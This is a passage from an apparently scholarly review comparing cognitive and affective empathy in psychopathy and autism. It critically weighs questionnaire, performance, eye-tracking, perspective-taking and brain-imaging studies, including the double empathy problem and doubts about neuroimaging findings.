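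Personal distress had a weaker negative correlation with psychopathic traits overall (−0.14), but the direction varied by trait. People high in boldness reported much less distress at others' suffering (−0.54), while those high in self-centred impulsivity reported more (0.20). Low distress in psychopathy may therefore reflect general fearlessness more than indifference to other people.

### Saying that one understands others and doing it

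The perspective-taking scale in the Interpersonal Reactivity Index is mostly about how often people try to see things from someone else's side. A person who could do so easily but seldom bothers should score low. Someone who constantly tries and fails should also score low if he is honest about the failures, but will score high if he doesn't notice them. The scale measures a habit, or the person's impression of it, and reveals little about ability.

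To test ability, researchers need tasks with right answers. In the Multifaceted Empathy Test, participants see photographs of people in emotional situations and choose the word that best describes how each person feels. In a 2026 study that used both kinds of measure, people higher in psychopathic traits rated their own cognitive empathy much lower (r = −0.54) but did not perform worse on the Multifaceted Empathy Test. If the researchers had used only the questionnaire, they would have reported a large cognitive difficulty. The gap between the two measures is large enough to take seriously, although the questionnaire or the sample may have been unusual, since the self-report correlation was more than twice Burghart and Mier's average.

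The same pattern appears among prisoners. In the Reading the Mind in the Eyes test, participants see only the eye region of a face and choose which of four words describes what the person is thinking or feeling. Inmates' scores on this test did not correlate with their scores on the Psychopathy Checklist. Comparing people within one prison population reduces the influence of differences between offenders and everyone else. However, the test depends heavily on vocabulary, and judging a photograph of someone's eyes is very different from talking with someone who is hiding something.

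Other tasks suggest that some cognitive difficulty remains. Burghart and Mier describe an experiment in which Dolan and Fullam gave offenders stories containing a faux pas, where a character unknowingly says something tactless. Offenders with psychopathy recognised and understood the faux pas as well as matched controls did, but were worse at grasping how the other character would feel about it. Shamay-Tsoory and colleagues found a similar difference between inferring emotions and inferring beliefs. Burghart and Mier conclude that psychopathy may involve difficulty working out what others feel, but not what they believe or intend.

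That would explain why classic theory-of-mind stories, which usually concern beliefs, so often show no difference. But the Multifaceted Empathy Test and the Eyes test, which both require people to identify emotions, also showed no difference. Perhaps callous people can name an expression they see but are worse at predicting an emotion from a situation, where they would also be least able to draw on their own emotional reactions. Nobody has pooled enough comparable tasks to confirm this, and several of the null results could be due to small samples.

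Performance tests suggest that people high in psychopathic traits have less difficulty with cognitive empathy than they report, and possibly none on some tasks. Self-report and performance are much harder to compare for affective empathy. Even the Multifaceted Empathy Test measures it by asking participants how strongly they feel with the person in a photograph, so its affective half is also self-report. Skin conductance measures arousal but cannot distinguish concern from alarm.

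### A wider gap in autism

Fatima and Babu's estimate for cognitive empathy (g = −1.26) is by far the largest difference in the first table. A difference that size would mean that a randomly chosen person from the comparison group outscores a randomly chosen autistic person about 81% of the time. For affective empathy, the figure would be about 66%. Both figures are larger than those for psychopathy, which is a reason to examine what the studies measured before concluding anything about autistic people.

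Results vary across studies partly because many samples are small. Song, Nie and colleagues (2019), in *Empathy Impairment in Individuals With Autism Spectrum Conditions From a Multidimensional Perspective*, gathered 51 studies from Eastern and Western countries, with 2,095 autistic people and 2,869 controls. The average study had about 41 autistic people, few enough for chance to affect the results considerably. Because earlier findings were so inconsistent, Song and colleagues also tested whether culture, gender and age influenced the size of the gap between autistic people and controls.

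A newer and larger meta-analysis, published by Cusson, Meilleur, Bernhardt and Soulières in *Clinical Psychology Review* in 2025, puts more emphasis on the choice of measure. Psychology Today's *The Autism and Empathy Myth* describes what appears to be the same work, a meta-analysis of 226 studies with more than 57,000 participants. On average, autistic people had more difficulty than others with cognitive empathy. The gap in affective empathy was much smaller, and it was no longer significant in the highest-quality studies alone.

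According to *The Empathy Deficit Isn’t Ours*, a post on the advocacy blog Autism Answers Back, Cusson and colleagues found that autistic people report as much empathic concern and emotional resonance as non-autistic people. The post gives the number of studies as more than 40, while the other account gives 226, so the two may describe different parts of the analysis. Their overall findings are similar, though, and more favourable to autistic people's affective empathy than Fatima and Babu's −0.58.

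The gap is no longer significant when the meta-analysis includes only the best studies. This is encouraging, but a gap can lose significance simply because fewer studies give a less precise estimate.

### What autism questionnaires count as empathy

According to Psychology Today, the largest differences came from scales that combine everything into a single empathy score, such as the Empathy Quotient. This questionnaire also covers social skill and communication. For example, one item asks whether the person finds it hard to know what to do in a social situation. An autistic person who worries constantly about her friends' feelings could truthfully agree, which would lower her empathy score.

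A scale like this will produce a large gap almost automatically, because difficulty with social situations is part of how clinicians diagnose autism. A similar problem arises with meanness and concern in psychopathy. In both cases, the empathy questionnaire includes some of the features that define the group, so the group's low scores partly reflect how it was defined.

Harrison and colleagues (2020), in *Empathy Measurement in Autistic and Non-autistic Adults*, reviewed 19 self-report measures of empathy used with autistic adults. They concluded that nobody yet knew whether the score differences reflected actual differences in empathy. They also called it alarming that researchers tended to use such measures to characterise vulnerable groups before validating them sufficiently.

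The size of the difference depends more on whether a questionnaire's items are about feeling for others or handling social situations smoothly than on whether it uses self-report. The Empathy Quotient is a self-report questionnaire, but so are the measures on which, by the blog's account, autistic people describe typical levels of concern.

### Performance tests in autism

If self-report exaggerates cognitive difficulty in psychopathy, it might do the same in autism. Empathic-accuracy tasks, which compare a viewer's judgements with the speaker's own ratings, give some support for this, because the gaps between autistic and other participants are often small. On the film task in *An Investigation of Behavioural and Self-Reported Cognitive Empathy Deficits in Adolescents*, for example, autistic adolescents were almost as accurate as controls, so the gap was much smaller than a g of −1.26.

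Films supply tone of voice, words, movement and context, while many older tasks show only a single photograph or a pair of eyes. Autistic people may do better with more cues, and most conversations provide at least some of these. But this task asked only how positive or negative the speaker felt. A participant who mistook embarrassment for fear could still score well, since both are unpleasant. The task may therefore miss errors that cause trouble in a friendship.

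The same adolescents' self-reports also did not clearly show that the groups differed only in cognitive empathy. Group membership accounted for about 9% of the variation in self-rated cognitive empathy, which was significant, and 6% of the variation in affective empathy, which was not. In samples this small, 9% and 6% are too close to show that the two components differ. In pairwise comparisons, the autistic adolescents did not differ significantly from controls on "online simulation", the tendency to put oneself in another person's position.

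Results on the Multifaceted Empathy Test give less support to the idea that autistic people's difficulties are purely cognitive. *Affective and cognitive empathy in adolescents with autism spectrum disorder* reports that autistic adolescents were less accurate than controls at identifying both positive and negative emotions. They reported sharing positive emotions about as much as controls did but responded less to negative ones, a difference nearly as large as the one in accuracy. Quinde-Zlibut, Williams and colleagues, in *Multifaceted empathy differences in children and adults with autism*, gave a juvenile version of the test to 184 people aged 8 to 59, 83 of them autistic. They also found that the difference in emotional resonance depended on whether the emotion was positive or negative. Averaging affective empathy into a single score loses this distinction, and a study using mostly sad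 faces could reach a different conclusion from one using mostly happy ones.

*Impairment of affective and cognitive empathy in high functioning autism* compared 34 autistic people with 33 controls on a text-based test. Participants read short descriptions of emotional situations and rated how a friend or stranger in that situation would feel, how they themselves would feel when imagining that person, and how they would feel if the situation happened to them. The autistic group scored lower on both cognitive and affective empathy, whether the other person was a friend or a stranger. They also reacted less when they imagined the situation happening to themselves, which statistically accounted for some of the difference in both kinds of empathy. So the low affective scores may reflect how autistic participants experience or report emotions in general, rather than a particular lack of feeling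 for others.

This test also scored each person's ratings against normative averages, so an unusual but sincere response counted as less empathy. That is defensible for cognitive empathy if the average is a good guess about what most people would feel. It is harder to defend for affective empathy, because someone who feels anger at a friend's bad news, when most people would feel sadness, has still reacted to it.

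Empathic-accuracy tasks have a better standard because they score answers against what the speaker reported. But if all the speakers are non-autistic, the tasks show only how well autistic people read non-autistic people. Durham University's *Autistic people are not mind blind* (2026), a commentary, describes an approach that treats communication breakdowns as mismatches between two styles of thinking and communicating. On this view, researchers should also test how well non-autistic people read autistic speakers. If they do equally badly, the measured gap would come partly from the pairing and not just from the autistic person. The commentary also says that the idea of autistic people as "mind blind" lacks a secure foundation. This is right if "mind blind" means a complete inability, since many autistic people do well on these tasks, but a mismatch of styles doesn't rule out an average difference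 in ability.

### Variation among autistic people

Average differences are also a poor guide to any particular autistic person's empathy. Brett, Preece and colleagues (2024), in *Empathy and Autism*, gave the Perth Empathy Scale to 239 autistic and 690 non-autistic people. They used a form of factor analysis that tests whether questions relate to the underlying trait in the same way in both groups, a kind of check that Harrison and colleagues found missing elsewhere. Empathy varied more among the autistic participants than among the non-autistic participants.

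A group with a lower average can still have a larger share of very high scorers if its scores vary more. Suppose autistic people average 0.3 standard deviations lower than non-autistic people on some measure, but their scores spread 1.3 times as widely. About 8% of autistic people would then score in a very high range that only 7% of non-autistic people reach, and about 18% would score in the equivalent low range, again compared with 7%. These numbers are only an illustration, but they show how autistic people who describe feeling too much for others and studies that report a lower average could both be right. A meta-analysis that reports only g does not show this difference in spread.

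### Whether the contrast is absolute

In psychopathy, affective empathy, and especially concern, is lower on average than cognitive empathy, but the difference is small enough that different questionnaires or a different mix of callous and impulsive participants could hide it. The claim that people high in psychopathic traits understand others perfectly well is based on performance tasks, which give it some support, but it does not fit the self-report results or the tasks that ask how someone in a given situation would feel. It would be more accurate to say that they can understand others in many test situations than to call their understanding "intact".

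The gap between cognitive and affective empathy is larger in autism than in psychopathy, and affective empathy comes closer to being fully intact. The best studies have not established any overall reduction in affective empathy, although autistic people may respond less to some negative emotions. Autistic people do have more difficulty with cognitive empathy on average, though many have none. The size of the average difference is very uncertain, ranging from large in Fatima and Babu's meta-analysis to barely visible on a film task.

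The pooled results don't support ranking the two groups against each other. In the first table, affective empathy is lower in autism (−0.58) than in psychopathy (−0.40), but almost nobody who works on either condition believes autistic people have less of it, and the studies that gave both groups the same tasks don't support that conclusion. The autism studies compare people with a diagnosis to people without one, while many psychopathy studies compare students or other volunteers who score high and low on a questionnaire, which tends to produce smaller gaps. The autism studies also used scales that count social awkwardness as low empathy. Despite these differences in method, the affective gap is usually larger than the cognitive gap in psychopathy and smaller in autism. This reversal still favours the view that empathy involves at least two partly separate abilities.

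## Being able to read minds and doing so unprompted

Almost every accuracy score in those meta-analyses comes from a test with an explicit question, such as what the person in a photograph feels. In ordinary life, people usually have to think of the question themselves. Suppose a manager moves a weekly meeting to half past five. If someone asks her whether that suits a colleague who collects his son from nursery at six, she will realise at once that it doesn't. She can take his point of view but didn't do so unprompted. Another manager might think of the colleague without a reminder but misjudge his feelings because she assumes he feels as she would. Both managers could do well on a standard test of cognitive empathy.

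People high in psychopathic traits may use their understanding of others only when they have a reason to. This could help explain the old puzzle of why they can manipulate people, which takes some understanding of them, yet often behave as if nobody else had a point of view.

### Offenders who take another view when told to

In *Psychopaths fail to automatically take the perspective of others*, Drayton, Santos and Baskin-Sommers (2018) tested this idea with men in maximum-security prisons in Connecticut. Their task showed a room with dots on the walls and a human avatar in prison clothes standing in the middle. On some trials the men judged how many dots they could see, and on others how many the avatar could see. The two numbers differed whenever there were dots behind the avatar.

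*Submentalising* (Gardner and Thorn, 2024) reports that people typically take about 50 milliseconds longer to report their own view when the avatar would see a different number. The avatar's view is irrelevant on these trials, so the delay suggests that people work it out anyway. Researchers call this altercentric interference. People's own view can also interfere when they have to report the avatar's.

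Baskin-Sommers assessed 106 male prisoners with Hare's checklist. According to part of an article from *The Atlantic* reposted by Genetic Literacy Project, 22 met the criteria for psychopathy, 28 did not, and the rest fell in between. The men high in psychopathy did not show the usual altercentric interference, in which the avatar's view interferes with people's reports of their own. But they could give the avatar's view when the task asked for it, and their own view interfered with those answers as much as it did for other prisoners.

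People who ignore the avatar can report their own view faster. The supposed difficulty therefore improves performance, which is unusual, so low effort or low intelligence can't easily explain the result. Neuroscience News' *Psychopaths’ Disregard for Others is Not Automatic* also reports that the men with high psychopathy scores and the least interference were more likely to have assault convictions. Hare's checklist gives points for aggression and crime, which weakens this evidence, because anything that correlates with the checklist is likely to correlate with assaults too. Counting the dots someone can see is also much simpler than noticing that they are frightened.

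*Reduced spontaneous but relatively normal deliberate vicarious representations in psychopathy* (Meffert et al., 2013) reports a similar pattern for affective empathy. The researchers scanned the brains of 18 offenders with psychopathy and 26 comparison participants during films of emotional interactions between hands, such as a caress or a slap. To identify the brain regions involved in experiencing such interactions, they also scanned the participants during similar interactions of their own. When the offenders simply watched the films, they activated these regions less than the comparison participants did. The difference became much smaller when the researchers told participants to feel with the people in the films.

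The sample was small, and the difference shrank but didn't disappear. An offender might also increase activity in these regions by imagining a slap on his own hand, without concern for the other person. But the result makes it hard to argue that people with psychopathy can't produce these responses. *Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy* makes the same point about much of the earlier research, in which participants only looked at pictures or listened to noises. A weak response under those conditions could mean that someone can't respond, pays less attention to emotional material, or is less motivated to respond.

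### The limits of asking

People with psychopathy have some trouble reading minds even when asked to. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* (Chang, Tillem and colleagues, 2021), a review from Baskin-Sommers's laboratory, found, like Burghart and Mier, that they had more trouble judging other people's emotions than their beliefs, but mainly in demanding tasks. In one study, adults with psychopathy could say that a cartoon character loved something, but had trouble judging whether she and another character loved the same thing. In another, adolescents high in callous-unemotional traits were worse at judging how the characters felt in a 15-minute film of a dinner party.

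The film may measure whether people read minds unprompted, as well as whether they can. Its questions are explicit, but a viewer who starts thinking about a character only when a question arrives may have missed something that would help answer it.

Gillespie and Abu-Akel (2025), in *Psychopathic meanness is associated with fewer over-mentalizing errors*, reported the opposite result with the same film. Among 92 adults, most of them young women, those with higher meanness scores made fewer errors overall and were less likely to read too much into a situation. But the average meanness score was 44 on a scale from 0 to 57, which is very high for healthy volunteers. If the researchers had scored the scale backwards, the true average would be a more ordinary 13, and the finding would reverse. There may be another explanation, but the result needs to be replicated before it can count as evidence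 that callous adults read minds unusually well.

### What the dots task measures

Drayton and colleagues' conclusion depends on the avatar's view causing the delay, but the direction his body faces might cause it instead. A figure facing left draws the viewer's attention to the left, which helps if all the dots are there but slows the viewer down if some are on the right. Researchers call this the "submentalising" account because it requires no inference about what anyone sees. Gardner and Thorn cite several studies in which arrows produced a similar effect, and one in which a desk fan did.

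Researchers can compare the two explanations by blocking the avatar's view. If participants keep track of what he sees, an avatar behind an opaque barrier shouldn't interfere with their judgements. Some studies have found this, while others have found that he interferes anyway. Results have been equally inconsistent when the avatar wears opaque goggles.

In the original task, participants see a digit and then the room, and decide whether the digit matches the number of dots. Gardner and Thorn tried to remove the effect of attention by showing the room first and then the digit alone in the centre of the screen, so no avatar could draw participants' attention aside when they answered. In their first experiment, with 77 participants, the delay was only about 15 milliseconds. From four experiments, they concluded that attention explained the delays in the original task.

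The errors were harder to explain. Participants still made more mistakes when the avatar's view differed from their own, and changes designed to reduce the effect of attention did not alter this pattern. But the extra mistakes occurred only when participants had to switch between their own view and the avatar's. Gardner and Thorn attribute them to the general effort of keeping two instructions apart, and see no independent evidence of automatic mind-reading. They also say their findings call into question the methods of other studies, including Drayton and colleagues'.

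O'Grady and colleagues take a middle position in *Perspective-taking is spontaneous but not automatic*, arguing that people work out others' viewpoints without instructions, but only when something directs their attention to the other person. They also attribute some of the disagreement to small differences in how researchers run the task. If they are right, evidence that attention affects the delay doesn't rule out perspective taking, because attention may trigger it.

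If attention explains the delay entirely, the prisoners high in psychopathy were less distracted by the direction a figure faced. That would fit an older theory that people with psychopathy concentrate narrowly on their current goal and miss other information, but it wouldn't show that the prisoners had failed to consider the figure's point of view. It would help to run a version of the task with arrows, because if men high in psychopathy also ignored those, the explanation would probably be attention in general. *Spontaneous Perspective-Taking and Psychopathic Traits*, a student project that set out to address some of these problems by studying people in the wider community, could cite only Drayton and colleagues as earlier work on psychopathy with this task.

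Meffert and colleagues' result doesn't depend on the dots task, and *Rational, emotional, or both?* cites a similar gap between spontaneous and deliberate processing in moral judgement. So it's plausible that people with psychopathy often don't use abilities they have, even if Drayton and colleagues misinterpreted the interference. But there is much less evidence for this than the frequent citation of these two experiments might suggest.

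### Autistic adults and anticipatory looking

The same question arose about autism because many autistic adults pass spoken false-belief tasks but still find social life difficult. *Mindblind Eyes* (Senju et al., 2009) tested whether such adults also track beliefs when nobody asks them to. It compared 19 adults with Asperger syndrome to 17 non-autistic adults.

*Social cognitive impairment and autism* describes the task. In a film, a puppet puts a ball in one of two boxes while a woman watches. A phone rings behind her, and while she is turned away, the puppet moves the ball to the other box and then removes it from the scene. When the woman turns back, an eye tracker records whether the viewer looks in anticipation at the box where she wrongly expects to find the ball. Because the ball is gone, viewers who look at that box aren't just looking at the ball's real location.

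The non-autistic adults tended to look at that box, while the adults with Asperger syndrome did not, even though they did well on the spoken tasks. Senju's group later found similar difficulties in autistic children aged six to eight. The usual interpretation is that most people have a fast system that follows beliefs automatically and a slower one for deliberate reasoning. On this view, autistic adults could rely on the slower system, which would work well in a test but be too slow for much of everyday conversation.

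Results from younger children weaken this interpretation. *Spontaneous Belief Attribution in Younger Siblings of Children on the Autism Spectrum* (Gliga, Senju and colleagues, 2013) tested 47 three-year-olds with an autistic older sibling and 39 children with no family history of autism. As a group, the siblings did not look ahead in the way the other children did, whether or not they turned out to be autistic. Failing the task may therefore reflect a trait that runs in families with an autistic child, but that trait can't cause autism by itself.

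More seriously, the task doesn't always work with non-autistic people. Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018), in *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, failed to reproduce the original result in 48 two- and three-year-olds, and again in a preregistered, tightly controlled replication with 78 children aged 25 months. Onda, Ichwansyah and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous theory of mind in autism*, note that others have failed to reproduce spontaneous belief tracking in non-autistic adults. If non-autistic people don't reliably look where the woman's belief predicts, then an autistic person who doesn't look there either may not lack any ability that non-autistic people have.

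Wu, Lim and colleagues (2024) responded by improving the task in *Do autistic adults spontaneously reason about belief?*. They used several trials instead of one, added matching scenes in which the actor's belief was true, and varied how hard it was to resist looking at the object's real location. Autistic and non-autistic adults did equally well on a spoken test, but the autistic adults' eye movements still did not correctly anticipate the actor's behavior in the false-belief scenes. Both groups had watched the important earlier events in the same way, so inattention can't easily explain the difference. This is the best evidence for Senju and colleagues' interpretation, although it comes from one study and the task has a poor record in other studies.

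The dots task doesn't show a comparable difference. In *Social Cognition and Friendships in Adolescents With Autistic-Like Experiences and Psychotic-Like Experiences*, a study of about 290 adolescents, autistic-like experiences were unrelated to how much the avatar's view interfered with the participants' own (p = 0.59). These adolescents did not necessarily have an autism diagnosis, so an autistic sample might give a different result. The tasks may also measure different things. Noticing what someone can see requires much less than remembering what she wrongly believes, and if the submentalising account is right, the dots task doesn't even require noticing what the avatar can see.

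*Empirical Failures of the Claim*, a 2019 critique, collects statements that mind-reading difficulties are universal in autism. Some of these add that the difficulties appear in older or more able people only when researchers use "sensitive, age-appropriate tests". With that condition, passing a test can't disprove the claim, because the test might not have been sensitive enough. Anticipatory looking is a legitimate measure of something that spoken tasks miss, but researchers should accept a good result on it as evidence against a difficulty as readily as they accept a bad result as evidence for one.

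### Understanding people unlike oneself

Both of these tasks assume that the difficulty lies in the person taking the test. Damian Milton, an autistic sociologist, challenged this assumption in *On the Ontological Status of Autism* (2012) by describing the "double empathy problem". He argued that when autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other, the difficulty lies in both of them, because they experience the world differently and each has trouble imagining the other's experience. Non-autistic people are the majority, so they tend to treat their own way of communicating as correct and the other person's as a deficit. Milton also thought autistic people often have more practice at understanding the other group, since they have to live among non-autistic people, while many non-autistic people seldom have to understand an autistic person.

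Some evidence supports the less familiar half of this claim, that non-autistic people misread autistic people. In 2016 Sheppard and colleagues filmed autistic and non-autistic people reacting to events such as a joke or a compliment. Non-autistic viewers guessed which event each person had experienced and were less accurate for the autistic people. But this could mean that autistic people's expressions are harder for everyone to read. To show that a mismatch between autistic and non-autistic people causes the problem, researchers have to test both groups with partners of both kinds.

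Crompton and colleagues did something similar in 2020 with a version of Chinese whispers. An experimenter told a story to one adult, who retold it to the next, and so on along a chain of eight. Some chains contained only autistic people, some only non-autistic people, and some alternated between the two. The autistic chains preserved the story as well as the non-autistic chains, but the mixed chains lost more details. Milton's account predicts this result. If autistic people simply communicated badly, we would expect the autistic chains to have done worst. However, the experiment had only 72 participants in nine chains, so one or two forgetful people could have changed the result considerably.

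A much larger replication, *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people* (Crompton et al., 2025), tested 311 people and found no significant difference between the three kinds of chain in how much information they retained. Autistic and non-autistic participants did tend to prefer interacting with people from their own group.

There was no clear sign of the breakdown that the double empathy problem predicts in mixed chains, or of a communication deficit in autistic chains. The preference for similar partners fits Milton's account, but people can enjoy one conversation more than another without understanding it better. Retelling a story also depends heavily on memory and may require little insight into the listener. A mismatch between partners might matter more in an argument, or when one person has to realise that the other is upset.

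Livingston, Hargitai and Shah (2025) argue that researchers have defined the double empathy problem too loosely for many of the existing studies to test it. This seems fair, since the term now covers accuracy, rapport, first impressions and willingness to talk to someone again, and a result on one of these is weak evidence about the others. Even so, the idea has exposed a gap in the older research. *Unique models of embodied cognition and eco-social niches* (2025) describes a recent shift from treating autism as one person's problem to studying how well people are attuned to each other, but researchers have still done far less to measure how well non-autistic people read autistic people than the reverse.

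### Understanding that does not reach the decision

A person's understanding of others can't affect her decisions unless she uses it unprompted. The manager knows enough to predict her colleague's problem, yet schedules the meeting as if she didn't. A machine could have the same fault, a problem of coupling, if it answered every question about its users' wishes correctly but never consulted those answers before acting.

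*Thinking about Others' Minds* applies this idea to psychopathy. On its reading of Drayton and colleagues, people with psychopathy take another person's perspective when it helps them reach a goal and ignore it when it doesn't. This may spare them from processing how their behaviour makes others feel.

A reminder can help show whether someone failed to think of another person or didn't care. If the manager changes the time as soon as someone mentions the nursery, she probably cared but hadn't thought of it. If she keeps the time, thinking of him earlier would probably have made no difference. Jones and colleagues' stories reminded boys how the victim felt, and boys with psychopathic tendencies still said they would care less when the aggression was for gain. So failing to think of the victim can't be the whole explanation, at least in those boys. Neither Drayton nor Meffert tested whether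 their instructions made the offenders treat anyone better.

The direction of cause is also uncertain. Drayton and colleagues suggest that a weak tendency to take others' perspective may be the cognitive root of the social and moral difficulties in psychopathy. But low concern could come first. A child who feels little when other people are happy or upset has less reason to keep track of their feelings, and after years with little practice might do so only on request. Comparing adult prisoners at one point in time can't separate these explanations. Following children over several years would help. So would testing whether people with psychopathy can learn strategies for considering others, a hope that Neuroscience News reports. If they learned to think of other people regularly and still treated them just as badly, the main problem would be a lack of concern.

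An autistic person who cares about others but doesn't always notice how they feel might only need to be told directly. If she already thinks about other people but reaches the wrong conclusion, telling her to do it more often would be less useful. The same is true of a non-autistic friend who confidently misreads her. In that case, both would do better to ask each other than to guess.

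## From noticing distress to caring about it

A reminder may get someone to notice another person's distress, but more has to happen before the distress changes what they do. Suppose a man slips on an icy pavement and cries out as a woman walks past. If she is wearing headphones, she may not hear him. If she does hear him, her heart rate will probably change and her palms will sweat slightly. We can infer little from this arousal about her attitude to him, because a car horn could have much the same effect.

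A passerby's arousal at seeing someone in distress can become personal distress, which she could relieve by crossing the road, or empathic concern, which crossing the road would not satisfy. Even if she feels concern, she might walk on because she is late or thinks someone else will stop. She could also help without feeling concern, for instance because she is a nurse and considers it her duty.

People don't always go through these steps in order. Someone can read about a stranger and feel concern for him with hardly any bodily arousal. But the steps help identify what an experiment has measured. Skin conductance, for example, shows only that someone is aroused, and a questionnaire about feelings doesn't show whether the person would act on them.

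### Blair's violence inhibition mechanism

Blair's explanation of psychopathy is based on arousal. In 1995 he proposed that people have a "violence inhibition mechanism", an idea he took from research on animals that stop attacking when an opponent shows submission. He thought that a sad or frightened face similarly interrupts an attack in people and causes unpleasant arousal. Trouble recognising fearful faces would weaken the mechanism at an earlier step, when a person notices distress.

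Blair's account also relies on children learning from a victim's distress. *Neurobiological basis of psychopathy* describes this as conditioning, in which the thought of hitting someone becomes unpleasant in itself, so the child has a reason not to hit anyone even when nobody is crying.

In *The Psychopathic Individual*, Blair and his colleagues (1997) tested the arousal directly by recording the skin conductance of 18 prisoners with psychopathy and 18 other prisoners as they viewed slides. The slides showed distress cues, threatening images or neutral images. The prisoners with psychopathy reacted less than the others to the distress cues, but the groups did not differ in their reactions to the threatening or neutral slides. The similar response to threat suggests that the prisoners with psychopathy were looking at the slides and could react to them.

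Other studies suggest the difficulty is less specific to other people's distress. Verona, Patrick and colleagues note that people with psychopathy have consistently shown weaker skin-conductance responses to signals that they are about to receive a shock or hear a loud noise. Heart-rate results have been less consistent. A threatening picture can't hurt anyone, so Blair's slides may have been too mild to reveal a weak response to personal danger. With groups as small as his, a study would also miss a difference of two-thirds of a standard deviation about half the time. Someone who reacts weakly to the prospect of his own pain might react weakly to other people's for the same reason.

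The violence inhibition mechanism has little to do with concern. A boy who stops hitting because he finds crying unpleasant is relieving his own discomfort, which is closer to personal distress than to concern. Conditioning makes this more useful, because once the thought of hitting is unpleasant, he can't escape the discomfort by leaving the room. But it would only discourage him from causing harm himself, and would give him no particular reason to help a child whom someone else had hit.

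### Imagining one's own pain and someone else's

Brain imaging results are more complicated. For *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*, Decety, Chen and colleagues (2013) scanned 121 men in a medium-security prison. The men looked at photographs of hands and feet in painful situations, such as a finger caught in a door, and in similar harmless ones. The researchers told them to imagine the events happening to themselves in some blocks and to someone else in others. Thirty-seven men scored 30 or more on Hare's checklist, 40 scored 20 or less, and 44 fell in between.

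When the men imagined the pain as their own, those with high psychopathy scores had a stronger response than those with low scores in the right anterior insula, a region that usually responds both to one's own pain and to the sight of another person's. When they imagined the pain as someone else's, those with high scores had the weaker response. The amygdala responded in all three groups when the men imagined their own pain, but when they imagined another person's, men with more of the interpersonal and affective traits of psychopathy tended to have a weaker response there (r = −0.26).

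The reversal suggests that men high in psychopathy don't simply fail to react to injuries, because then they should have reacted weakly to the same photographs under both instructions. Decety and colleagues also cite a study in which young people with psychopathic traits had weaker amygdala and insula responses when they imagined injuries to others, but not when they imagined their own pain.

There are several reasons to be cautious about inferring what the men felt. The published t values imply that each group difference in the insula was roughly 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations, but they come from the points of greatest difference, which tends to exaggerate them. The two points were about 13 millimetres apart, so the reversal may not have occurred in exactly the same part of the insula. The insula also responds to many striking or threatening events besides pain. The response to another person's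 pain correlated negatively with the antisocial traits on Hare's checklist (r = −0.25) nearly as strongly as with the interpersonal and affective ones (r = −0.27), so the weaker response was not specific to callousness.

The instructions may matter too. Decety asked the men to imagine another person's situation, and someone can picture a stranger's trapped finger without trying to feel anything about it. Meffert asked participants to feel with the people they saw, which narrowed the gap between offenders and others.

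When imagining another person's pain, men with high psychopathy scores responded more than men with low scores in the ventral striatum, a region involved in anticipating reward. The response correlated at 0.21 with the interpersonal and affective traits, which accounts for only about 4% of the variation. Decety and colleagues suggest that these men may have found the other person's distress pleasurable or exciting. That is possible, but the paper reports no ratings of what the men felt, and activity in this region isn't enough to show that they enjoyed it.

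Yoder, Harenski and colleagues (2022), in *Psychopathic traits modulate functional connectivity during pain perception and perspective-taking*, used the same task with 109 women in prison, 27 of whom scored at least 30 on the checklist. They searched the whole brain and found no region where the response to pain or to the change of perspective varied significantly with psychopathy scores. The scores did predict differences in connectivity, meaning how closely activity in separate regions rose and fell together. Interpersonal and affective traits predicted shifts in the opposite direction from antisocial traits.

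This isn't a straightforward failure to replicate, because the prisoners were women and the study searched the whole brain, which requires stronger evidence than checking a few chosen regions. Yoder and colleagues had also predicted that any effect on activation would be minimal. But Decety, Harenski and Kiehl worked on both studies, so inexperience with the task can't explain the different results. The reversal in the insula needs independent replication in a large sample before it counts as strong evidence.

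### Doubts about the imaging evidence

Much of the imaging research on psychopathy is similarly inconsistent. *Psychopathy and medial frontal cortex* (Deming, Griffiths and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 101 MRI studies of adults. It covered three areas along the inner surface of the frontal lobes that theories of psychopathy often mention, including the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the anterior cingulate cortex. Of the 1,573 tests for a relationship with psychopathy, 85.4% were not significant. The significant results were widely scattered within these areas.

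These figures are compatible with small real differences in the brains of people with psychopathy. About 15% of the tests were significant, more than the 5% expected by chance at the usual threshold, and studies with more statistical power found effects slightly more often. But researchers may have left null results unpublished, which would inflate the 15%. The tests also came from many kinds of task, so the review doesn't show how often studies of other people's pain find a difference.

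The doubts extend to the amygdala, which is central to Blair's account. Deming and colleagues cite recent reviews that found the amygdala less consistently related to psychopathy than researchers had thought. *Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy* reports little difference in amygdala activity between offenders with different levels of psychopathy when they simply looked at unpleasant pictures. The researchers suggest that their pictures may have evoked too many different emotions.

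Reviews may have made the evidence look more consistent than it is. *Is the Psychopathic Brain an Artifact of Coding Bias?* reports that about two-thirds of the original findings on brain structure were null, even excluding openly exploratory studies. Reviews still tended to emphasise the positive findings. The MIT Press Reader's *The Neuroscience of Psychopathy Has a Spin Problem* makes a similar criticism of at least 45 reviews published between 2000 and 2022, most of which described the imaging evidence as supporting a brain disorder. These critics are not independent of each other, since the article's author has worked with Jalava and Griffiths, who also co-authored Deming's review.

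*Mapping the psychopathic brain* defends the opposite view. The researchers pooled 27 samples, with 609 people high in psychopathy and 699 controls, and argued that findings in different brain regions converge on a single network. This is possible, since problems in different regions can disrupt the same network. But if the analysis started from the regions where studies had found differences, the many null results could not count against the network account.

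The evidence from young people seems a little more consistent. *Psychopathy and callous unemotional traits in adolescence* reports that, across studies, adolescents high in these traits had less activity in the anterior cingulate and insula. Berluti, Ploe and Marsh, in *Emotion processing in youths with conduct problems*, found the most consistent differences in areas including the amygdala and temporal cortex. These results give some support to the idea that these young people respond weakly to other people's distress. They don't identify a brain response that could reliably show whether a particular person cares about others.

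### Autistic people's responses to distress

In a 1999 study, Blair showed autistic children the same three kinds of picture that he had shown the prisoners. Like the comparison children, they had stronger skin-conductance responses to pictures of people in distress than to neutral pictures. The two studies suggest that psychopathy can reduce arousal at another person's distress, while autism leaves it largely unaffected. However, one study tested adult prisoners and the other tested children, so the participants differed in much more than diagnosis.

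Later work has mostly also found that the average difference in autism is small. *Autonomic nervous system responses to social stimuli among autistic individuals* (2024), a meta-analysis, found a small, statistically non-significant overall difference between autistic and non-autistic people, though results varied widely between studies. The groups did differ significantly on measures that mainly reflect the parasympathetic system, which slows the heart and calms the body. On measures that also reflect the sympathetic system, which prepares the body for action, they differed only when participants had to take an active part in a social interaction.

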